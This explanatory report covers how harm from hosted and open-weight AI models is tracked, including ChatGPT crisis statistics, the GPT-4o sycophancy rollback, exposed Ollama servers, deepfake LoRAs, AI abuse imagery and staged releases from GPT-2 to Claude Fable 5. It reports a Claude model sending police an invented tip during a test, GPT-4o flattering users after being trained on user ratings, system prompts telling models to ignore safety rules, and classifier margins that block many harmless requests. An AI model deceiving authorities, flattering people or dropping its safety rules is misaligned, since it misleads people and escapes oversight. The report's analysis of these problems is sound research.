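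People who misuse AI often divide their work between several companies' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with websites and social media accounts. Each operator then sees only part of the operation. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI relied on Anthropic's published findings to make one link between cases. Operators can therefore share some of the information they need through public reports, but only after one of them has finished its investigation and decided to publish.

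Detection can be slow even when no customer is trying to hide anything. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The number of published cases has grown. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a page in a catalogue of security research, lists one group label for Anthropic's espionage report and 37 for a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Misuse may have increased, Anthropic may have become better at finding it, or the September report may have had a broader scope.

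### Users in distress

Operators can also look for signs that their own customers are in trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the number of people was about

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000.

The Australian Psychological Society reports the same total, and also reports that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers could count them twice.

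With such small percentages, even a very good detector can produce a badly wrong total. Suppose it catches everyone who is at risk but also flags one in every 1,000 people who aren't. Among 800 million users, it would wrongly flag about 800,000, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million, and the true number would be about 400,000. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but missed half the people at risk, the true number would be 2.4 million. These error rates are invented, but a reader would need the real ones to judge how far to trust the estimate. The yearly total would also depend on how many people are counted in more than one week.

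The 1.2 million figure is also not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of those people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found ChatGPT helpful. To learn whether harm or help was more common, researchers would have to follow people after their conversations and compare them with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. An operator's logs don't contain that information. Families have sued OpenAI over users' deaths, but a few cases can't establish the average effect either.

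An operator can change how its model answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced by 65–80% the answers that fell short of its standards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers meeting the standard rose from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide and from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis.

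The improvement is large, but many people could still receive poor answers. If 9% of real answers about suicide still fell short, and each of the 1.2 million people received one answer about suicide a week, 108,000 people a week would receive a poor one. The real number could be lower if OpenAI tested the model on unusually hard conversations, or higher because most people exchange many messages. OpenAI also wrote the standard used to judge the answers. A clinician might have chosen a different standard, and an answer can meet OpenAI's without helping the person.

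Still, nobody else had this information. A newspaper can report on one family, and researchers can ask people whether they confide in a chatbot, but only the operator could search hundreds of millions of users' conversations. Those searches depended on people having told ChatGPT things they might not have told a doctor. Someone who objects to operators reading political conversations also has to consider whether these searches are acceptable.

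### The flattering update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised them and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so it mattered that the company could restore the older model for everyone, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights.

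The fault arose partly from how OpenAI used feedback from users. In this kind of training, a model receives scores for its answers and gradually learns to give answers that score higher. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

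OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the model was sound, because people enjoy flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers' instructions covered tone and style but not specifically sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because the A/B results were good.

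OpenAI could correct the fault quickly, but it first learned how serious the fault was from public complaints. It had an enormous amount of data from its customers, and some of that data had made the problem worse. A company that hosts its model can measure how often people come back or press a button, but it is much harder to measure whether they made a bad decision because ChatGPT praised it.

OpenAI published two explanations of the flattery. Willison (2025) had called the first "relatively thin", but welcomed the second as far more detailed, like the reports engineers write after a service fails. The second explained how the company builds and tests its updates, which outsiders could not have worked out from using ChatGPT. OpenAI did explain its own mistake, but millions of people had already seen the flattery, so the company couldn't have kept it secret, and this was an easier test of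 its openness than a fault only it could see.

### What outsiders can check

Since 2023, a group of mostly university researchers has scored AI companies on how much they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. A company gets a point for each of 100 yes-or-no questions on which it has disclosed enough. The first two editions had 32 questions about what went into a model, such as data and labour, 33 about the model itself, and 35 about its distribution and use.

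| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Where the information came from | Researchers gathered what was public | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave the average company 15.7 of the 35 points (45%) for transparency about distribution and use. Companies were least open about impact, including who a model affects, which industries use it, and how people can seek redress. Only developers of open models shared anything about the applications people had built with their models, and they shared little. Companies that hosted closed models shared nothing, although they were in a better position to know what people had built.

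Scores rose in 2024, partly because companies had to submit reports that included information they had never published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the average had since fallen. Use and impact were again among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing. IBM, which mainly serves businesses, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably hold more records of how people use AI than almost anyone else, but all three were in a middle group that averaged 36.

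Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions, scored a different set of companies, and searched for the information themselves when a company, such as Anthropic, didn't submit a report. But some companies did disclose less. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, didn't disclose the computing and energy it used, though it had in 2024.

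Publishing weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among companies that published their main models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They don't expect market pressure to produce much more information on several of the subjects companies are most secretive about, including how models are used and what impact they have.

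The index is limited as a check on operators because it awards points for disclosing information, and what a company discloses can be wrong. The 2025 questions cover whether a company reports misuse and how often it enforces its rules. Somebody would have to examine the company's records to know whether its answers are complete. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure not to release data about use, even when the public would benefit. Unless a law requires a company to report an incident, the company can choose whether to publish it and how much to say.

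Outsiders sometimes find evidence in other ways. Lautman reports that in July 2026, the investigators INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't connect those subscriptions to the Russian group that OpenAI exposed three months later. Researchers also found records of Claude Code sessions that a hacker who attacked South Korean banks had left in publicly accessible folders. Both discoveries depended on documents that the people involved would presumably have preferred to hide.

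OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence campaigns in two and a half years, or about one a month. That could be most of the campaigns that used its models or a small fraction of them. The number it caught can't tell us which, but comparing it with what other people find might. Suppose an operator finds 30 campaigns in a year and journalists, working separately, find 20 that used the same operator's model. Six campaigns appear on both lists. The operator has then found 6 of the journalists' 20, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all campaigns, the total is

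30 ÷ 0.3 = 100,

and it has missed 70 of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

For AI, it is hard to tell which campaigns appear on both lists. An operator has its customers' account and payment records, while journalists have leaked invoices or a trail of fake articles, and neither usually publishes enough for the other to find a match. A regulator with access to both sets of evidence could match more campaigns. The estimate would still be too low if operators and journalists both tended to catch careless groups, because careful ones would be missing from both lists.

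## What is known about open-weight models in use

Nobody keeps a complete record of what people do with a model after they download it. Researchers can still count downloads, scan the internet for computers that run open-weight models, read how people describe the altered versions they share, and examine harmful images that turn up. A large number of downloads or running models may indicate little about harm, because many downloaded copies are never used and most use harms nobody.

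### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face logs the downloads of every model on its site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses those logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers worked for Hugging Face, and the team used internal records that are more precise than the public counts.

Raw download counts are a poor measure of use because software often downloads models automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M during routine tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of the downloads. For many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of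 models more than a year old, which tend to come from outdated software.

Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators. Downloads started to concentrate again in 2025, this time around Chinese developers. Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14%.

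The most popular uploader that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. When somebody downloads a repackaged copy, the count on the original developer's page doesn't change, so a developer that watches only its own page will underestimate how far its model has spread. Longpre and colleagues can credit these downloads to the original developer only if they know which model the copy came from.

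Derived models are harder to count than downloads. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several others or trained on another model's answers. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of use. Qwen has more than 170,000 derived models, but more than half of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads when Longpre and colleagues collected their data.

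Most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the median download was a model with 406 million weights, although very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion. Many of the small models classify text or images and can't hold a conversation.

Longpre and colleagues say downloads are at best a proxy for use, better suited to following trends than to exact measurement. Their data also includes only models that were still public when they collected it. If Hugging Face deletes an abusive model, its past downloads disappear from the data, which therefore lacks some of the models a study of harm would most need.

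### Exposed servers

A scan of the internet can find models that are running. For 293 days, researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Normally only that machine can reach the program, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

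The scanners saw 36% of these hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of sightings. Somebody looking for a dependable server to misuse would therefore have far fewer than 175,000 to choose from. The 175,000 total may also include some computers more than once, since a home connection's internet address can change.

The scanners could query each host for the models it held and what those models could do. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families, and most models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. On 48% of hosts, the software offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other programs. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. However, the scanners couldn't see every prompt, and a model fine-tuned to stop refusing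 doesn't need such a prompt. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of text models fine-tuned this way.

A scan like this misses everyone who left Ollama's default setting alone, as well as people who use other programs. It also doesn't show what anyone asked the models to do. SentinelLABS warns that strangers could use exposed machines to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, but the scan can't measure how often they do. If it happens, the traffic will seem to come from an ordinary household, and an investigator who traces it will find the machine's owner, who is also a victim. The researchers couldn't tell what kind of network was involved for 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method.

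The hosts were spread over thousands of networks, but nearly half used the same compressed format. A flaw in how models in that format process text could affect many hosts at once. Open weights let many people run these models, but those people still depended on a few developers.

### Deepfake generators

Some altered models have names and descriptions that show what they are for, whereas a download of Llama doesn't show what the person wants it for. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched for image generators that people had fine-tuned to depict real individuals. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a generator a new subject. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

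Hawkins and colleagues collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads, or about 430 each. People uploaded almost 2,400 that month. Monthly uploads had jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released the weights of its Flux image generator. Not all of the subjects were celebrities in the usual sense. One model tagged both "Celebrity" and "Instagram" depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

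Hawkins and colleagues then labelled by hand 15,349 versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. They found no sign on the models' pages that any of these people had consented.

It is less clear how many of the models people used for sexual images. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude". The site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels, so the tags probably understate sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons. Someone who downloaded a model could have made thousands of images with it or none, and some people presumably wanted harmless ones. The survey also missed models that people kept on their own computers or shared privately.

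Despite these gaps, this count is better evidence of harmful use than a count of general-purpose models, because a model of one particular woman has few uses other than making pictures of her. It supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image generators add considerably to this danger. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google sells access to a competing hosted image generator, but anyone could repeat the count from public data.

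### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, counts how many of them are AI-generated. In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the count rose from 4,512 to 6,310. *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that these figures cover only still images.

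The rate of growth depends heavily on what the IWF counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that it found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Over the same period, the number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two measures can grow at different rates because one report may lead to a single image and another to hundreds.

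AI-generated material was still a very small part of what the charity dealt with. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of abuse material that year, so the 491 made up about 0.16%. The AI-generated material was more extreme than the rest, however. Of the 3,443 AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

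The IWF can count only what it finds, so more searching would raise the numbers even if people made no more images. It is also rarely possible to tell from a picture which model made it. Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this material. They cite, among other sources, the survey by Hawkins and colleagues, which is weak support because it found no models designed for photorealistic images of children. The claim is still plausible, because someone running a model at home doesn't face an operator's filters.

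But open-weight models don't account for all AI-generated abuse material. In 2025 the IWF also found such material on AI companion sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media. Somebody operates each companion site, whatever model it uses. Hosted models from large companies can also produce sexual images of real people, as xAI's Grok has done.

### Resold access to hosted models

The evidence on hacking is more recent and involves both kinds of model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Security teams had developed such programs to test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used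 in a breach at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the programs being widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models through accounts they control. It isn't clear how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. The rise began within weeks of Zhipu publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but attackers were also adopting the new programs in those months and could run them on resold access.

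Resale weakens the claim that hosting keeps use visible. Suppose a reseller has 20 accounts with an operator. One attacker sends 1,000 malicious requests through the reseller, other customers send 19,000 harmless ones, and the reseller spreads them all evenly. The operator then sees 20 accounts, each with 1,000 requests, 50 of them malicious. It can read all the requests, notice the pattern and close every account. But it doesn't learn who the attacker is, and the attacker can switch to another reseller the same day. Anthropic has caught accounts reselling Claude, so operators do detect some resale.

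A company that hosts a model can therefore see the requests more reliably than it can identify the people who send them. The reverse can be true when an open-weight model runs on a rented server, because the cloud company knows who pays for the server but doesn't normally read what that customer asks the model.

Organisations may be able to notice an attack without either kind of record. Martin reports that these programs are noisy because they search exhaustively, which makes them easy to detect. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the programs exploited were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also warned that later programs might be quieter. A company can block a noisy attack without learning which model the attacker used or who the attacker was.

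### Who else can track harm

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies may still be able to see or stop some of what people do with the model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that government controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. Deepfake generators are a good test of what other companies can do, because several companies handle them.

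Model-sharing sites can identify the account that uploaded a file, delete the file and ban the account. This could be quite effective against deepfake generators, since a few people make a large share of them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the "Celebrity" models on Civitai. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the users had uploaded only one.

Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual example pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found far more deepfake generators on Civitai than on Hugging Face.

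| Models examined, December 2024 | Civitai | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 3,872 |
| Of these, made to depict real people | 799 (11%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| Versions of Flux | 3,072 | 1,286 |
| Of these, made to depict real people | 1,085 (35%) | 186 (14%) |

The rules may explain only part of the difference, because Civitai specialises in image generators and Hawkins and colleagues examined only LoRAs there. Hugging Face's stricter rule also hadn't kept out nearly 200 such models, which suggests that the site acted mainly on complaints. Casper and colleagues, citing a 2025 report by Maiberg, write that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

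Civitai was much stricter about children. It told the child-protection organisation Thorn in 2024 that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making abuse images, and that it removed about five to ten models a month. This seems to have worked on the site itself, where Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant for photorealistic images of minors. Yet the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in 2025 than in 2024, and more still images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The blocking may have prevented an even larger increase, but it didn't stop people who already had a suitable model, made their own or got one privately.

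For models of adults, enforcement was weaker and uploads kept growing. In December 2024, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Deleting them all would have made them harder for newcomers to find, but it wouldn't have affected the copies people already had. The survey ends that month, so it doesn't cover the effects of any later removals.

**Cloud providers** can shut down a rented server or cancel a customer's account. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 32% of the exposed Ollama hosts, or about 56,000, were on the largest cloud companies' networks, so a few companies could have warned or disconnected many owners. SentinelLABS notes that nobody has equivalent control over a computer in someone's home. Tracking through cloud providers is therefore least useful for deepfakes, which people can make entirely at home and which are the misuse of open weights with some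 of the clearest evidence. Kembery (2024) had warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small models would escape forms of oversight designed for large data centres. Tracking is most promising for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs dozens of expensive chips and is much more likely to run in a data centre where somebody knows the customer.

Payment companies know who paid whom, and they can refuse to serve a site. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 NBC News investigation into deepfake pornography that people bought with Visa and Mastercard. On Civitai, however, the makers of "Celebrity" models received only about $1,500 in total tips, roughly 50 cents per uploader, so cutting off that income would deter hardly anyone. A payment company would have more influence over the site itself, which sells the tokens people use for tips, but it couldn't affect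 files that people share for free.

**Platforms where the images appear** can act without knowing anything about the model, often because a victim has reported the images. In Britain, people under 18 can report sexual images of themselves to the Report Remove service. In the first six months of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software.

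The IWF's analysts assess the images and work to get illegal ones removed and blocked, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The charity also keeps a list of hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known image when someone uploads it again. It added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025. The list protects a victim equally well whether the picture came from an open-weight model, a hosted one or Photoshop, but it does nothing about a picture kept at home or sent through a service that doesn't check the list.

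Platforms usually can't trace an image back to the model that produced it. Developers could help by building a watermark into the weights, so that whatever the model produces carries a hidden signal. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning or compression, which are among the most common changes people make to open-weight models. They also found no mention of any method for tracing a model after release in the published documentation for 16 prominent models and model families, though some developers may use one without disclosing it.

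Someone who wants to hold a developer accountable for publishing a model's weights would first have to show that a deepfake picture came from that model, which is harder without a watermark. The missing watermark matters much less for holding the person who posted the picture accountable, because the police may be able to identify them from their account on the platform.

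## How staged releases have worked, from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

After a developer publishes a model's weights, tracking harm falls mostly to other people. A staged release gives the developer a chance to find some problems earlier, while it can still change its plans. This works only if four conditions are met.

The first step must be smaller than the last one, so that less can go wrong. It can be a weaker model, a smaller group of users, or the same model with stricter safeguards. But a first step can be too small to reveal rare problems. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance.

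The developer also needs a way to observe what people do at each step, and enough time to study it. Solaiman writes that substantial research into social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Finally, the developer needs to decide in advance which findings would delay or cancel the next step. Otherwise, a company that is losing customers to a competitor can nearly always find a reason to go ahead.

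### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained four sizes of the model but at first published the weights of only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It published the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in the meantime.

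| Number of weights | Published | Average credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not tested |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. They took the opening sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 continuations of it. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

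The average score rose by 0.65 between the 355-million and 774-million models. Doubling the size again added only 0.19, which could be due to chance. This suggested that publishing the largest model would add little to the danger from models people could already download, which is the kind of evidence a staged release should produce. But all the stories continued the same article, and an average can hide the best results, while a propagandist would publish only the best stories. Nineteen readers gave the largest model's story full marks, compared with 14 for the next largest. In an earlier study, Kreps and McCain had picked out the most readable stories by hand, and people found those from the two largest models about as credible as real Times articles.

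Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and GROVER, a system that can detect machine-written text, failed to flag most of their output. But GROVER almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two in every hundred of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to be suspicious.

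OpenAI also built its own detector, which was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model. But half of the texts in that test were machine-written. If only one article in 100 were machine-written, and the detector made mistakes 5% of the time on both human and machine writing, people would have written about five of every six articles it flagged. Solaiman and colleagues thought platforms would also need other clues, such as how quickly an account produces text.

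OpenAI had four research partners, who had to report to it every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submitting the paper to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, though only on safety grounds. These terms make sense for research into terrorist propaganda, but they also let the company block papers by some of the people best placed to criticise it.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but it found only a few explicit plans and no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by the time of the May release. OpenAI acknowledged that it was much less able to see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

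Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. OpenAI's own monitoring partly supports this complaint, whatever the company intended. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had led people to discuss misuse.

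Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could do it. OpenAI withheld its largest version until November. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that by then secrecy no longer gave much protection, because a motivated group could replicate the results.

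OpenAI started with a much smaller version of GPT-2, looked for harm in several ways and spread the release over nine months, but it lacked a clear rule for stopping. It wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its decisions, but it didn't say how many examples, or how serious, would make it keep the largest model private. The lack of visible misuse is also hard to interpret, because the staging may have worked or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

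### Two leaks

A stage can also end before the developer has learned much from it. Solaiman reports that the hosted stage of Stable Diffusion's 2022 release lasted only 12 days before the weights leaked. Most of the research that OpenAI's partners did on GPT-2 would have taken longer than that.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers whom it approved one by one. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and anyone could download them. Meta had a list of who received the models, but each researcher held a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to end the restricted stage of the release.

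The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4% with four recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. OpenAI noticed this problem in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues warned that adding partners made an early release more likely. A developer that shares weights therefore has to choose between learning from many people and keeping the model contained. Hosting mostly avoids this choice, because a partner who misbehaves can pass on a password but not the model, and the operator can cancel the password.

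### From larger models to wider access

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing a series of larger and larger models, each permanently. Now, partly because hosting became common, it usually means letting a few people use one hosted model and then letting in more. The developer may also withhold some features at first, such as fine-tuning, or software that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself.

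The newer kind of staged release is much easier to stop, but the term has also become vaguer. A company could let favoured customers try a product for a week and call that a staged release, even if nobody uses the week to look for harm.

Staging also matters less when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, because users of the previous model have already shown most of what people are likely to do with the new one. A developer that tests its models thoroughly before release and monitors them well afterwards may gain little from an extra stage. But few developers do both well, and occasionally a new model is much more capable than the last.

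### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable at hacking, on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model of similar ability.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose these examples, but Mozilla and Cloudflare are in a good position to judge flaws in their own products.

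In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. The British tests in April support Anthropic on a slightly different point, because they measured how well models carry out attacks, and a model can be much better at exploiting flaws without being much better at finding them.

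Schneier's complaint resembles the one about GPT-2 in 2019. In both cases, outsiders had to rely largely on the developer's account. A company may be right that its product is dangerous even if it benefits from saying so.

Glasswing did have a condition for general release. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company yet had strong enough safeguards to release such a model generally, and that it would do so once it had developed them. Eighteen days later, it decided that its safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before the launch, so it may well have made rapid progress. But it hadn't published a test that the safeguards had to pass, and it judged them itself. The condition also covered only safeguards, not how many of the flaws people had repaired, although the programme was meant to give defenders time to repair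 them.

The choice of partners also limited what Anthropic could learn. Banks and software companies can show how well a model finds flaws, but they don't try to trick it into helping with a crime. The first stage tested the model much more thoroughly than it tested the safeguards the public version would need.

### One model in two tiers

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June it released a new model in two versions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the two are identical except that Fable 5 doesn't answer requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives worse answers about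 building advanced AI. The restrictions on distillation and building advanced AI also protect Anthropic from competitors.

This arrangement is tiered access, which can last indefinitely. A staged release is supposed to end with everyone having the model, but Fable 5's users may never get what Mythos 5's users have.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5 and what it produces. If they detect a forbidden subject, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) explains. Some requests are hard to classify. A request to find the security flaws in a program could come from its owner or from a thief, whereas a request to build a chain of exploits is plainly dangerous and one to fix a spelling mistake in a program is plainly harmless.

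Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because classifiers make mistakes, a wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who finds a trick to get slightly past the classifiers will probably obtain something harmless that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

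Such a margin can block many harmless requests. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 of every million programming requests are dangerous. A narrow margin misses 5% of these and blocks 2% of the harmless requests, while a wide one misses 1% but blocks 8% of the harmless requests.

| | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow margin | 50 | 19,980 |
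| Wide margin | 10 | 79,920 |

The wide margin stops 40 additional dangerous requests but also blocks almost 60,000 additional harmless ones, about 1,500 for each dangerous request it stops. This could be worthwhile if the dangerous requests would lead to attacks on hospitals, but may not be if the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 takes over in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average, according to legost.in's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At that rate, someone with 20 sessions a week would run into the restrictions less than once a week on average. But the rate varies widely between users. VKTR reports that most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so a biology student would often trigger the classifiers, while a novelist may never notice them. Users who are redirected still get an answer, but from a model that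 normally costs half as much.

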